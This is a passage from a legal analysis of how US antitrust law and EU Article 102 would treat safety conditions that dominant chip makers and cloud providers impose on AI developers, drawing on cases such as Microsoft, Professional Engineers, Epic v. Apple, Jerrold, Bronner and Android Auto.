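The court applied these steps separately to each of Microsoft's restrictions. Microsoft's licences stopped computer makers from removing the Internet Explorer icon, changing the way Windows started up for the first time, or replacing the Windows desktop with another interface that launched automatically. These restrictions made it harder for them to promote Netscape's competing browser. Microsoft said it was keeping Windows stable and consistent, and a chip maker might make a similar claim about security. The judges rejected this justification for most of the restrictions because Microsoft's only evidence was a document it had written itself. But they allowed the ban on replacing the desktop, holding that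 preventing such a drastic change to Windows outweighed the ban's small harm to competition.

A supplier with a long list of safety terms should likewise expect a court to judge each term separately. The court could uphold a duty to verify where chips are and strike down a ban on other makers' chips in the same contract.

The burden of proof also matters. Windows 98 sometimes opened Internet Explorer even when the user had chosen another browser. Microsoft gave technical reasons for this and won on that point because the government did not rebut them. It lost on mixing the browser's code into the same files as the rest of Windows, because it offered no good reason for doing so.

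Microsoft also argued that it could use its copyrights however it liked. The judges said this was no more correct than claiming that someone cannot be liable for how he uses his own baseball bat. They would probably respond similarly to a cloud provider that defended a condition on the ground that it owns the servers, although ownership is a stronger defence when a supplier only refuses to deal.

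Few cases reach the fourth step. In *Epic Games v. Apple* (2023), the Ninth Circuit said its own precedents required this final weighing but doubted that it was wise.

### The argument that competition is dangerous

The National Society of Professional Engineers, with about 69,000 members, had an ethics rule against competitive bidding. An engineer could not discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The government sued, and the Society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners, making bridges and buildings less safe.

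In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether it did, calling the defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." The Court accepted that competition might lead some suppliers to sell defective work. But Congress had decided in the Sherman Act that competition is good for the country, so an industry that thinks competition is too dangerous has to persuade Congress.

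In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), a group of dentists had agreed not to send X-rays to dental insurers, who wanted to see them before paying for treatment. The dentists said that insurers would rely on the X-rays alone and refuse to pay for care that patients needed. The Supreme Court found no evidence that this had happened. It also held that the dentists were repeating the engineers' argument by assuming that customers with more information would make dangerous choices.

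Both cases involved agreements between competitors. Acting alone probably helps a supplier at the first step, where the plaintiff has to prove harm. It helps less at the second, because the D.C. Circuit said in *Microsoft* that courts weigh harms and benefits in a similar way under Sections 1 and 2 of the Sherman Act.

The scope of these decisions is less clear. On a narrow reading, they reject only a defence that depends on reducing competition. If the engineers' rule protected the public at all, it did so by stopping price competition on every project, however simple. A chip maker that insists on safety testing is objecting to a careless practice, and developers who do the testing can still compete freely. On this reading, the chip maker's safety argument would survive unless the company said it wanted to slow a dangerous race between AI developers, which is almost exactly the argument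 the engineers made.

On a broad reading, a benefit counts only if it improves competition, so safety for third parties is irrelevant however the supplier achieves it. The Supreme Court's language mostly supports this reading. In *Professional Engineers*, the Court confined the inquiry to the effect on competitive conditions. *NCAA v. Alston* (2021) was a unanimous decision about payments to college athletes. In it, the Court said that it had regularly refused special treatment for restraints that serve "uniquely important social objectives beyond enhancing competition", and gave *Professional Engineers* as an example.

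Antitrust experts have started to apply this point to AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust: The Bounds of Safety Cooperation* (2026) surveyed experts about agreements between AI developers. One objected to letting agencies and courts weigh benefits unrelated to competition against competitive harm. The expert thought *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids this, and that accepting safety benefits would invite claims for whatever other social goals were fashionable. Another pointed to a long history of industry groups setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

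The broad reading probably reflects current law better, but it is less strict than it sounds, because a supplier can often describe safety as an improvement in what it sells.

### Safety as part of the product

Apple successfully used safety as a defence in *Epic v. Apple*. Epic, which makes the game Fortnite, wanted to distribute iPhone apps outside Apple's App Store and to use its own payment system. Apple said that its rules let it check every app for fraud and malicious code, partly by human review. The Ninth Circuit accepted this as a competitive benefit because many people want a secure phone, and security set Apple's phones apart from its competitors'. If Apple had to open its system, buyers would lose the choice between a closed system and a more open one.

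Epic proposed a milder rule modelled on Apple's Mac computers, which can run software from outside Apple's store after Apple has scanned it. The court required an alternative to be virtually as effective as Apple's restrictions without costing significantly more. Apple kept the restrictions because Epic had shown neither that scanning would catch what human reviewers catch nor how Apple would be paid.

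The decision helps a chip maker, but Apple's position was easier in two ways. First, according to Koh (2026), in *Surgical Instrument Service Company, Inc. v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc*, Apple had only about 15% of the world smartphone market, so people who disliked its rules could buy another phone. Nvidia's customers have fewer alternatives. Second, Apple was protecting its own customers.

Epic did win an order under California law that required Apple to let apps link to other ways of paying. Apple allowed the links but charged a 27% commission on purchases made within seven days of a click. In April 2025 the trial judge held Apple in contempt. Mint's *Epic Games lawsuit* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding in December 2025 but let Apple argue again about what commission it may charge, and that the Supreme Court later declined to pause the ruling.

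The Supreme Court has since agreed to hear Apple's appeal. The justices will decide only whether Apple's response to the order was contempt (Thubron, 2026, *Apple's fight with Epic over App Store fees reaches the Supreme Court*). The outcome should not affect the 2023 ruling on security. The appeal was still pending in late November, when 32 states and the District of Columbia backed Epic (Levytam, 2026, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*).

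### When publishing a specification would do

A supplier with a genuine safety concern can still lose if it could have dealt with the concern without excluding rivals. The oldest cases on this point involve machines and the supplies they used.

IBM leased tabulating machines, which read data from punched cards, on condition that customers used only IBM's cards. It said that cards of the wrong size or thickness, or with flaws that conducted electricity, could cause errors that nobody would notice. In *IBM v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court did not doubt that bad cards were a problem. But other companies could make good ones, and IBM already let the federal government make its own for 15% more rent. The Court said that IBM could warn customers about unsuitable cards and could make a lease conditional on cards that met its specifications, but could not insist that the cards came from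 IBM.

*International Salt v. United States* (1947) was similar. The company leased machines that dissolved rock salt or added salt tablets to canned food, and required customers to use its own salt because impure salt clogged the machines. The Supreme Court agreed that a company may set reasonable standards to keep its machines working. But it rejected the company's defence because nobody had claimed that the machine was "allergic to salt of equal quality produced by anyone except International."

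Under these cases, a supplier can impose a technical safety condition at fairly low legal risk if it publishes what a chip or monitoring tool must do and accepts any product that does it. EU courts likewise rejected a safety defence in *Hilti*, in which a maker of nail guns argued that competitors' nails were unsafe.

A specification doesn't always work, however. In the early 1950s Jerrold Electronics sold equipment that brought television to towns too far from a transmitter for ordinary aerials. Because the equipment was delicate and few people knew how to install it, Jerrold sold it only as a complete system, with a contract for its own engineers to service it. In *United States v. Jerrold Electronics* (1960), a federal trial court in Pennsylvania held that these requirements had been reasonable at first, because a series of failures could have ruined the new business before it was established.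 As other people learned to do the work, that reason became weaker, and Jerrold could not show that the requirements had remained necessary. The Supreme Court affirmed without an opinion.

*Jerrold* is probably the most useful precedent for a chip maker that wants to tie its own security software to a new generation of chips. The chip maker could argue that nobody else yet knows how to monitor the chips safely. But it would have to keep checking whether that was still true, and setting an end date at the start would help. Because AI hardware changes quickly, a supplier might claim that every new chip begins another launch period. A court should be sceptical of that claim, which would make a temporary exception permanent.

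### Two medical-device cases

Recent litigation over medical devices is the closest modern parallel, because the sellers had strong market positions and a mistake could injure someone.

Biosense Webster, a Johnson & Johnson company, makes the CARTO 3, a machine that maps the heart during certain procedures. It also makes the catheters that go into the heart. Innovative Health reprocesses used catheters by cleaning and testing them, and sells them for less. Hospitals relied on Biosense's specialists to operate the machine during procedures, and Biosense withdrew those specialists when a hospital used a competitor's reprocessed catheter.

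According to MedTech Dive, a Johnson & Johnson spokesperson said its actions were good for competition and met its responsibility for patient safety. Innovative pointed out in its complaint that Abbott, another manufacturer, supports its mapping machines whoever supplies the catheters. US regulators had also cleared the reprocessed devices, which makes it harder for a competitor to argue that they were dangerous.

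In May 2025 a California jury found for Innovative after two hours of deliberation. AMDR's *Analysis and Select Evidence and Testimony* (2025) gives the damages as $147,406,481, tripled to $442,219,443. Innovative is a member of AMDR, the trade association for companies that reprocess medical devices, so the paper's selection of evidence is one-sided. But some of the documents it quotes are strong evidence against Biosense. The company had put chips in certain catheters that stopped them from working after one use, and an employee wrote in an internal email that "the main driver" was to prevent competitors from reprocessing them.

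In August 2025, the judge confirmed the damages and a permanent injunction (MLex, 2025, *Injunction against Biosense Webster in antitrust case affirmed by US judge*). In February 2026, Biosense asked the Ninth Circuit to overturn the verdict (Berg, 2026, *J&J Unit Appeals $442M Catheter Antitrust Loss To 9th Circ*). Innovative filed its response in May 2026 (Koenig, 2026, *9th Circ. Told To Reject J&J Unit's $442M Antitrust Appeal*). The court has apparently not ruled yet.

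The appeal may not produce a ruling on safety. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), which supports Innovative, answered two of Biosense's arguments in its brief, about how to define the market and how to calculate damages. Juries do not give reasons, so the verdict is only indirect evidence of what this jury thought about patient safety.

Surgical Instrument Service (SIS) repaired instruments for hospitals, including those used by the da Vinci surgical robot. Intuitive Surgical, which makes the robot, had more than 99% of the US market for soft-tissue surgical robots, according to SIS's expert. A counter in each of the robot's instruments typically disables it after ten uses. Intuitive says it added the counter because of engineering limits and patient safety, but one of its founding business plans described earning recurring revenue from instruments that hospitals could reuse only as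 often as the company allowed.

Koh, who wrote the Ninth Circuit's opinion, explained that Intuitive's marketing department set the target number of uses and that the company then tested safety only up to that number. Rebotix, SIS's partner, tested a sample of instruments through 29 uses and found no deterioration. A smaller sample lasted more than 50 uses. In 2019 SIS began offering instruments with reset counters for 40% less than new ones. About six hospitals used the service for about six months, without evidence of harm to patients. Intuitive then warned them that they were breaking their contracts and that it might stop servicing their robots, and all of them left SIS.

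Intuitive said that outside companies could apply for its approval. SIS replied that Intuitive had no established process for approving repairs to these instruments until November 2022. Intuitive had approved dozens of other companies' products, but according to SIS these were things like detergents and trays. The only two approvals for modified instruments came years later, when Intuitive settled lawsuits. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that a reasonable jury could find the prospect of approval illusory.

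The same decision revived SIS's claims, which had failed in 2025 because the trial judge planned to give the jury too strict a test for defining the market. *9th Circ. Revives $140M Robo-Surgery Antitrust Case* (Foretek, 2026) values the case at $140 million. The full Ninth Circuit declined to rehear it in October (Kim, 2026, *Full 9th Circ. Won't Review Surgical Robot Antitrust Fight*). No jury has yet decided whether Intuitive's restrictions were lawful, and the appeals court expressly took no position on whether they served patient safety.

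A chip maker that promises to accept equivalent security tools could face the same complaint about how it approves them. The promise would do little to help its defence in court if it had never written down what a tool must do to qualify, or if it approved tools only after their makers sued.

### How plaintiffs prove pretext

A pretext is a stated reason that did not actually motivate the conduct. The *Kodak* photocopier litigation shows how a plaintiff can expose one. Kodak said that it kept independent companies from repairing its machines because bad repairs would damage its reputation. The Supreme Court noted in 1992 that Kodak let owners repair their own machines, even though those owners were just as likely to blame Kodak when something went wrong. Kodak also claimed that buyers could work out the lifetime cost of a photocopier but could not tell a bad machine from a bad repair.

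After the case returned to the lower courts, Kodak relied on its patents. As the U.S. Department of Justice explains, the Ninth Circuit presumed that a wish to exclude others from patented work was a valid reason, but found that the plaintiffs had rebutted this presumption by showing that the reason was a pretext. Kodak was withholding thousands of parts, only 65 of them patented, and its parts manager testified that he had not thought about patents when the policy began. The jury's award came to $71.8 million after tripling, though the appeals court ordered a new trial on part of it. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, later refused to follow this approach to patents but made an exception for illegal tying.

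Four kinds of evidence would matter most in a dispute over a safety condition:

- **Internal documents.** If a chip maker's staff discussed a verification rule mainly as a way of keeping AMD out, its later statements about smuggling would be hard to believe.
- **Uneven enforcement.** A supplier that cuts off one careless developer while serving another in which it owns a stake needs a good explanation for the difference.
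- **Timing.** A rule that follows a documented theft is more credible than one that follows a competitor's product launch.
- **Secrecy.** A supplier that wants buyers to behave more safely has every reason to tell them the rule. The American Antitrust Institute notes that Biosense left its policy out of its contracts with hospitals.

A jury often has to decide what a company's true reason was. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit revived two class actions against Align, which makes Invisalign teeth aligners, because Align's real reason for ending compatibility with a competitor's technology was still in dispute, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Revives Antitrust Suits Against Invisalign*. A company that cannot win before trial may prefer to settle, even if its safety concern was sincere.

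The D.C. Circuit said in *Microsoft* that intent matters only so far as it helps a court understand the likely effect of the conduct. A bad motive therefore does not settle a case, since a company can adopt a useful security rule partly because it expects to make money from it. Sincere concern for safety also does not justify a rule that excludes competitors without making anyone safer.

### Catastrophes and the chip market

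Apple's customers wanted secure phones, and Biosense could at least say that it was protecting patients treated with its equipment. A chip maker that tries to prevent an AI catastrophe is mostly protecting people who are not its customers. A developer might pay more for chips without the safety condition, since it bears the cost of testing while everyone shares the benefit. If buyers openly resent the condition, the chip maker will struggle to argue that it makes the chips more appealing.

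Courts have not settled whether a benefit outside the market can justify harm inside it. In *United States v. Topco Associates* (1972), the Supreme Court said that private firms may not give up competition in one part of the economy because they think this will increase competition in a more important part. In *Alston*, it noted a similar argument from outside parties but did not resolve it, because the parties themselves had not pursued it. The Ninth Circuit also left the point open in *Epic v. Apple*. All three discussions concerned benefits to competition in another market. A lower risk of catastrophe is not a benefit to competition, so it is further from what courts usually count.

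Counting the prevention of mass deaths as a benefit would make the fourth step nearly useless, although ignoring it seems perverse because it matters more than the price of chips. Suppose a supplier claims that its rule lowers the chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion by one in 10,000. The expected benefit is $1 billion, and if the supplier raises its estimate to one in 1,000, the benefit rises to $10 billion. A judge has no reliable way to choose between those estimates, and a large enough disaster would justify almost any exclusion. The supplier would also be deciding which of its customers' projects were too dangerous while having a financial interest in the answer.

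These are good reasons for judges to be reluctant, but weaker reasons for the law as a whole to ignore the risk. In *Professional Engineers*, the Supreme Court left that choice to Congress.

In the meantime, a supplier would do better to rely on benefits to its own customers. Location checks can help buyers recover stolen chips, and cloud customers benefit if the provider keeps dangerous code off shared machines. A chip maker could also argue that a serious accident would frighten people away from AI and hurt all of its customers, but this is more speculative and would justify nearly any rule. Complying with export controls is a more concrete reason, as long as the condition does not go much further than the law requires.

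### What the supplier in each example could argue

The chip maker in example A probably needs a defence only if it extends verification to every AI chip on the site and accepts only its own signature format. Preventing theft and smuggling is a legitimate aim, but *IBM* suggests that the chip maker could instead publish its security requirements and accept any chip that meets them. If no common standard existed yet, the chip maker could rely on *Jerrold* for a limited period. That defence would be more convincing if the chip maker were helping to write a standard that AMD and Google could use.

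The cloud provider in example B has the weakest defence, because it judges a competitor's safety test results itself. It could argue that it needs to protect its servers and other customers. But an independent evaluator could examine the model and tell the provider only whether it had passed, which would protect them equally well without revealing the competitor's plans. The provider would also have to show that its own models face the same test and that it has delayed one that failed. It could also argue that it is protecting the public from a model that might be dangerous, but courts are least likely to count that kind of benefit.

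The chip maker in example C, which requires its own monitoring software, is in much the same position as IBM with its cards. It can specify what the software must detect and how well it must resist tampering. If a buyer's existing tools do the same job, the chip maker has little reason to insist on its own. It would have a better case if publishing a specification would reveal chip features that the monitoring relies on and so help thieves defeat them. It would have to prove this with engineering evidence, and a plan to earn recurring revenue from the software would hurt its case with a jury.

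## When European law treats a supplier's condition as an abuse

A dominant supplier has less freedom in the European Union than a monopolist has in the United States. A dominant supplier that built its product for other companies to use can break Article 102 by withholding it from a competitor or supplying it on unfair terms, even if the competitor could survive without it. The supplier gets protection comparable to *Trinko*'s only for something it built solely for its own use.

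Nvidia's chips and rented cloud capacity are products for sale, so a dominant supplier of either would usually face the less protective rules. It is most at risk when it imposes safety conditions on its own competitors. Customers that don't compete with it can also challenge a condition as unfair in itself, which they cannot do under section 2.

### The special responsibility of a dominant firm

The Commission's September 2026 Guidelines are its first full account of how dominant firms unlawfully exclude competitors. They took effect on October 10, according to White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* (2026).

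In *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), the European Commission accepts that a firm may become dominant by being better than its competitors. But a dominant firm has a "special responsibility" not to distort competition, and may have to give up practices that smaller firms can use freely. A chip maker with Nvidia's market share therefore could not defend a safety condition merely by showing that AMD imposes the same one. The Commission does not have to prove that the firm meant to exclude anyone, although internal documents that describe such a plan count against the firm.

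A dominant firm can also be responsible for what its distributors do when they carry out its policy. Unilever's distributors in Italy had required bars and similar outlets to buy all their wrapped ice cream from Unilever. In 2023, the Court of Justice held that Unilever could be responsible for this if the distributors were applying a policy it had decided alone. So a dominant chip maker that has cloud companies apply its safety condition to developers can't avoid responsibility on the ground that the cloud companies applied it.

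### The general test

Conduct is abusive if it departs from competition on the merits and is capable of excluding competitors, unless the firm can justify it. Competition on the merits means winning customers with lower prices, better quality or new products. A chip maker that offers better protection against theft competes on the merits, even if its competitors lose sales. It would depart from the merits if it misled a regulator about the dangers of a competitor's chips, stopped buyers from choosing between chips on quality, or gave its own AI business an easier safety test than it gave competing developers.

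The Commission treats conduct as exclusionary if it makes it harder for a competitor to enter a market or grow. The effect must be more than hypothetical, but it need not have happened yet, and the conduct need not affect a minimum share of the market. A dominant firm also can't defend itself by showing that the rest of the market has room for a few competitors. US courts, by contrast, usually look for foreclosure of a substantial share, often 40% or more. In Europe, a condition that affects only a handful of customers can be abusive if a new competitor particularly needs them. The leading AI developers are probably such customers, because a new chip gains credibility when one of them trains a model on it.

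The Commission does not always have to prove both parts of the test separately. It can skip the separate steps if the conduct could exclude an equally efficient competitor or is harmful by its nature. It can also skip them where EU courts have developed a specific test for the practice, as they have for tying and outright refusal to supply. White & Case point out that most exclusionary practices have their own test. Safety conditions on access to compute mostly lack one, so the general test matters more for them than for most disputes.

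### Refusing to share something built for private use

The strictest test for a plaintiff comes from *Bronner* (1998). Oscar Bronner published *Der Standard*, an Austrian newspaper with 3.6% of national daily circulation. A much larger publisher, Mediaprint, ran the only nationwide service that delivered newspapers to homes in the early morning. Bronner offered to pay to join the service, but Mediaprint refused.

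The Court of Justice did not accept Bronner's argument. He could sell newspapers by post or through shops and kiosks, even if those methods worked less well. He also had to show that a second delivery service would be uneconomic for a publisher with a circulation comparable to Mediaprint's, not just that his own newspaper was too small to support one.

The European Commission's Guidelines keep two conditions from *Bronner*. The input must be indispensable, meaning that the firm asking for it can neither obtain a substitute nor realistically create one. The refusal to supply it must also be capable of eliminating all effective competition from that firm, and a marginal presence in a few niches does not count as effective competition. If the input is intellectual property, the firm must usually want it for a new product that the owner does not offer.

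These conditions protect the owner's property and its incentive to invest, much as the Supreme Court sought to do in *Trinko*. But they apply only if the owner developed the input "solely for its own use". Nvidia's chips and Amazon's public cloud were not developed solely for their owners' use. The Commission calls limits on such products "access restrictions" and applies the general test to them, without requiring that the input be indispensable. The input's importance still matters, because it makes exclusion more likely.

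| What the dominant supplier does | Must the input be indispensable? | What the Commission must show |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to share an input it built solely for itself | Yes | The refusal could eliminate all effective competition from the firm that asked |
| Withholds an input it built for others to use | No | Departure from the merits and capability to exclude |
| Supplies an input on unfair or unreasonable terms | No | Departure from the merits and capability to exclude |

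### How two cases narrowed the strict test

Slovak Telekom owned the wires that connected Slovak homes to the telephone network. In 2005 the national regulator required it to let competing broadband companies use them. The Commission later found that from 2005 to 2010 the company had offered access on unfair terms and at prices that would have caused an equally efficient competitor to lose money. Slovak Telekom argued that the Commission should have proved that the wires were indispensable.

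The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Cases C-152/19 P Deutsche Telekom AG v Commission* (2021) rejected that argument. An order to open a private network interferes heavily with the owner's freedom of contract and property, but an order to improve the terms of access interferes less because the owner has already let competitors in. The Court left in place a fine of about €38 million on Slovak Telekom and its parent, Deutsche Telekom, and another of about €19 million on the parent alone.

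Verizon's statutory duty to share its network helped it in *Trinko*, but Slovak Telekom's duty counted against it, because a company that had never been free to refuse access could not claim the protection the law gives to refusals. A compute supplier without such a duty could argue that *Slovak Telekom* doesn't apply to it. But the Court's reasoning about remedies wasn't limited to companies with a duty to share, and a later case also weakens the argument.

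Capacity Media's *Refusing to deal outright* criticized the ruling for giving every dominant firm an incentive to refuse altogether. This worry is reasonable for safety conditions, because a supplier that would have served a risky developer under close supervision might decide that serving nobody was legally safer.

In 2018 the energy company Enel launched JuicePass, an Italian app for finding and reserving electric-car chargers. It asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto, which displays phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused. It first said that only media and messaging apps were compatible, and later cited security and the cost of creating a new template, the software tool that developers use to adapt their apps. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million. According to Van Bael & Bellis (2025), Google mainly argued that access to Android Auto could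 not be indispensable because drivers increasingly used JuicePass without it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) held that Google's refusal to give an app access to Android Auto could be an abuse even if the app could operate without it. Google had developed Android Auto for other companies to use as well as itself, and it was enough that access would make the app more attractive. The refusal could harm even an app that kept growing. Google could refuse to create a new template for the app if the template would compromise the platform's security or was technically impossible. Otherwise it had to create one within a reasonable time, and could ask for appropriate payment.

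After *Android Auto*, a dominant firm that sells to the public gains little by refusing outright rather than offering bad terms. Capacity Media's worry still applies to firms that have not yet opened a product to outsiders.

*Android Auto* concerned a digital platform, but the Commission applies the rule from that case to any "input", including ordinary goods and services. The Commission's reading is probably right, because the Court had protected buyers of physical goods long before. In *Commercial Solvents* (1974), the Court upheld a finding of abuse against a chemical company that stopped selling a raw material to an Italian drug maker because it wanted to make the finished tuberculosis drug itself. A chip maker could still object that a chip sold to one developer is unavailable to the next, while one more app takes nothing away from other apps. That objection has some force during a shortage,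 and no EU court has yet applied the rule to AI chips or cloud computing.

The Commission still cites *Commercial Solvents* for the rule that a dominant firm may not disrupt supplies to an existing customer that competes with it downstream, provided the customer follows regular commercial practice and places ordinary orders. A supplier might argue that a developer that skips safety testing isn't following regular practice. That argument would be more convincing if most developers ran those tests.

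### Google's chips as the hard case

Google began using its TPUs in its own data centres in 2015 and renting them to cloud customers in 2018, and it now sells them too. Its shares of the chip and cloud markets are both well below the 40% used as a guide to dominance, so for now the problem is mostly hypothetical for Google. But a dominant company could easily go from using its chips only in-house to renting and selling them.

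If a court looked at why Google first designed the TPU, it would treat the chip as built for private use, and a developer that Google refused to supply would have to satisfy *Bronner*. The developer would almost certainly fail, because Nvidia's chips are a substitute. If the court looked at how Google uses TPUs today, the general test would apply.

The second reading fits the case law better. Noerr's *Easier access to non-essential digital platforms and other facilities* treats existing outside access as a sign that the *Android Auto* rule applies. Skadden's *CJEU Ruling Supports Third-Party Access to Dominant Digital Platforms* (2025) reports the Court's reasoning that giving more companies access does not fundamentally change a business model that already gives some companies access. Google also designs new generations of TPU while it has outside customers, so it can hardly claim to design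 them only for itself.

The answer is less clear when a company reserves a new generation of chips, or a particular cluster, for training its own models. A developer would describe the input as TPUs, which Google sells, while Google would describe it as an unreleased chip or a private cluster that nobody outside the company has ever used. The outcome could depend on which description the court accepted. Google's description would be more persuasive if it had consistently kept that hardware to itself than if it had rented similar hardware to everyone except one competitor.

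This line between private and commercial use gives companies a reason not to sell their chips, even though selling them is good for competition. A company that keeps all its chips has the protection of *Bronner*. If it starts selling some, it may have to justify every later refusal to supply once it is dominant.

### When a supplier writes the rules for its competitors

FIFA and UEFA, the governing bodies of world and European football, run their own competitions and required other organizers to get their approval before starting new ones. When a group of clubs announced a breakaway Super League in 2021, the two bodies threatened to exclude the clubs and their players from official tournaments. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *European Superleague* (2023) that the approval rules were unlawful because nothing ensured that FIFA and UEFA would apply them in a transparent,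 objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate way.

Weatherill (2024), an Oxford law professor, traces the ruling to *MOTOE* (2008), in which a Greek body had a say in whether others could hold motorcycling events while it organized its own. He explains that the criteria must be clear and precise enough to prevent arbitrary use of the power. The conflict of interest and the lack of criteria were enough, so the Court did not have to find that FIFA had rejected a competition for selfish reasons.

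The European Commission now lists rules of this kind as harmful by nature if they let a dominant firm keep competitors out of the market at its discretion. The Commission does not have to prove exclusionary effects separately, and it considers a successful justification very unlikely.

*European Superleague* may cover a supplier that sets safety rules for competing AI developers, but the question is unsettled. In its announcement, reprinted in Lawyers Week's *The FIFA and UEFA rules on prior approval of interclub football competitions*, the Court referred to any dominant firm with the power to decide the conditions on which potential competitors may enter the market. That wording would fit a cloud provider that approves competitors' models. The provider could not avoid the rule just because no government had made it a regulator, since FIFA and UEFA are also private bodies.

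The provider would, however, have a good argument that its position differs from that of FIFA and UEFA. They could punish clubs and players for taking part in another organizer's competition, while a cloud provider that checks only the models on its own servers leaves developers free to release them elsewhere. The Commission also limits the category to firms with "regulatory" functions. If ordinary contract terms counted as regulation, any dominant supplier that competed with its customers would be a regulator, and the separate rules on access restrictions would be largely redundant.

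A court is more likely to apply *European Superleague* if developers cannot reach the market without the supplier's approval. Suppose a chip maker with 90% of the market also sold AI models, and required developers to get its permission before releasing models trained on its chips. Developers would then need its permission whichever cloud they used, much as a new football competition needed FIFA's approval whichever stadiums it used.

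Even a supplier outside this category has good reason to adopt the same safeguards, because the Commission also cites unfair or unclear terms as an example of an abusive access restriction. It could publish the test and the passing standard in advance, apply both to its own models, set a deadline for its decision, and let an outside body hear appeals.

A supplier that doesn't compete with its customers may still run some risk of an abuse finding. In July 2026 the Court ruled on FIFA's regulations for football agents, who represent players and coaches in transfers. Skadden's *European Court of Justice Marks Pathway for Sports Associations’ Governance* (2026) lists a compulsory FIFA licence and probity checks among the rules that agents had challenged. FIFA doesn't work as an agent, but MLex's *National courts must assess FIFA agent rules' compliance with EU law* (2026) reports that the Court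 described it as dominant in the market for agents' services in international transfers and left a German court to assess the rules. A chip maker that sells only to developers with a safety framework also decides who is fit to work in a neighbouring market, though it has much less control than FIFA if developers can buy other chips.

### Conditions that cover the buyer's other business

A supplier's condition can cover more than the product it supplies, as in Google's agreements with phone makers. Google licensed its app store and search app only to phone makers that promised not to sell any device running a version of Android it had not approved. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)* (2026) records the Commission's finding that this promise was unrelated to the licences and obstructed competing versions of Android. The Court upheld Google's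 fine of about €4.1 billion, which also covered other restrictions.

Facebook won its American case partly because its 2011 rule limited only what apps did on Facebook. The promise Google required from device makers covered even devices that didn't carry its apps. A chip maker that required a safety framework for all of a developer's work, including work on AMD chips, would also reach beyond its own product. But the framework wouldn't stop the developer from using AMD chips, whereas Google's condition kept competing operating systems off phones.

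### Unfair terms as a separate abuse

Article 102 also forbids a dominant firm from imposing "unfair trading conditions". Imposing them is an exploitative abuse, meaning it harms the firm's customers directly, and a customer can complain about it even if no competitor has lost anything. The Commission left exploitative abuses out of the Guidelines, so suppliers must rely on older cases.

*BRT v SABAM* (1974) concerned a Belgian society that collected royalties for composers and required them to assign it very broad rights. The Court held that a dominant society could abuse its position by imposing obligations that were not absolutely necessary for its purpose and that unfairly limited its members' freedom. In 2024 the Commission fined Apple more than €1.8 billion for preventing music-streaming apps from telling iPhone users about cheaper subscriptions elsewhere. It called the restriction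 an unfair trading condition because it was neither necessary nor proportionate for protecting Apple's commercial interests. Apple appealed.

A safety condition is most likely to be treated as an abuse when it demands more than its purpose requires. For example, a supplier does not need a developer's training data to check whether chips are still in the right country. But it can be hard to say what a fair safety condition would be, because regulators have no standard contract to compare it with, and enforcement is much rarer against unfair terms than against exclusion.

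Article 102 also prohibits applying different conditions to equivalent transactions when this puts some customers at a competitive disadvantage. In *MEO* (2018), a Portuguese television company complained that a royalty-collecting society charged it more than a competitor. The Court said that different treatment alone was not enough to establish an abuse, and that a dominant firm usually has no reason to drive out its own customers. A chip maker that held a stake in one developer and excused it from its safety condition would have a reason to drive out that developer's rivals, even if they were also its customers.

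### How much weight the Guidelines carry

The Guidelines mostly summarize court decisions, but they also give the Commission's own view where courts have not ruled. EU courts are free to disagree with that view. National courts and competition authorities may use the Guidelines but do not have to follow them. The Commission must give reasons and respect equal treatment if it departs from them. A supplier that relies on the Guidelines is therefore better protected against the Commission than against a developer who sues in a national court.

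The European Commission argues on its page *Application of Article 102 TFEU* that the Guidelines will make the law more certain for businesses and enforcement more consistent across Europe. Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the FTC, agrees in *Competing Too Well* that they organize the law usefully, but he thinks they leave the Commission too much discretion. It can find an abuse because exclusion is plausible, without showing material harm to consumers, and it can use qualitative evidence for the benefits that are hardest to measure, such as security. He also thinks the category of conduct that is harmful by its very nature works like a presumption of illegality.

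White & Case take a milder view. They say the Commission softened its 2024 draft, which would have presumed harm from more kinds of conduct, but still sets a relatively low bar for finding exclusion when the conduct doesn't involve prices.

Abbott's criticism matters for safety conditions because such conditions rarely involve prices and have benefits that are hard to quantify. However, some of what he criticizes, including the lack of a minimum-effect requirement, comes from the Court of Justice, so the Commission could not have removed it. His objection to the category of inherently harmful conduct is also weaker for rule-makers than for other firms, because a supplier can avoid the part of the category that applies to rule-makers by publishing clear criteria and following them.

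### The three examples under Article 102

The chip maker in example A makes its chips for sale, so a developer it turns away for lacking a safety framework or refusing location verification does not have to prove the chips are indispensable. The developer still has to identify a competitor that the condition could exclude, and a chip maker that sells no AI models has no obvious one. The condition is probably lawful if the chip maker applies it evenly and collects no more location data than it needs, although the agents' case leaves some doubt. Nvidia's position would be slightly weaker, because it publishes models and has backed OpenAI and Anthropic.

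The cloud provider in example B, which demands competing developers' safety test results and may suspend a developer if it objects to them, would be at serious risk of liability under Article 102 if it were dominant. The developer would not have to show that the provider sacrificed profits, as it would under *Aspen Skiing* and *Novell*. The Commission could point out that the provider sells cloud capacity to the public, that it has cut off an existing customer, and that it judges a competitor's results by standards it never wrote down. The developer's ability to move to another cloud would reduce the harm but might not defeat the claim, since a developer delayed by a few months can lose its lead. The provider's best defence is that no large cloud company is clearly dominant today.

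In example C, in which buyers must run the chip maker's own monitoring software, the Commission would apply its specific test for tying. The chips and the software must be separate products, the chip maker must be dominant in chips, buyers must be unable to get the chips without the software, and the tie must be capable of excluding competitors. The third condition is met even if the software is free and buyers can run another program beside it. The EU's lower court settled that point in 2007, in a case about the media player that Microsoft bundled with Windows.

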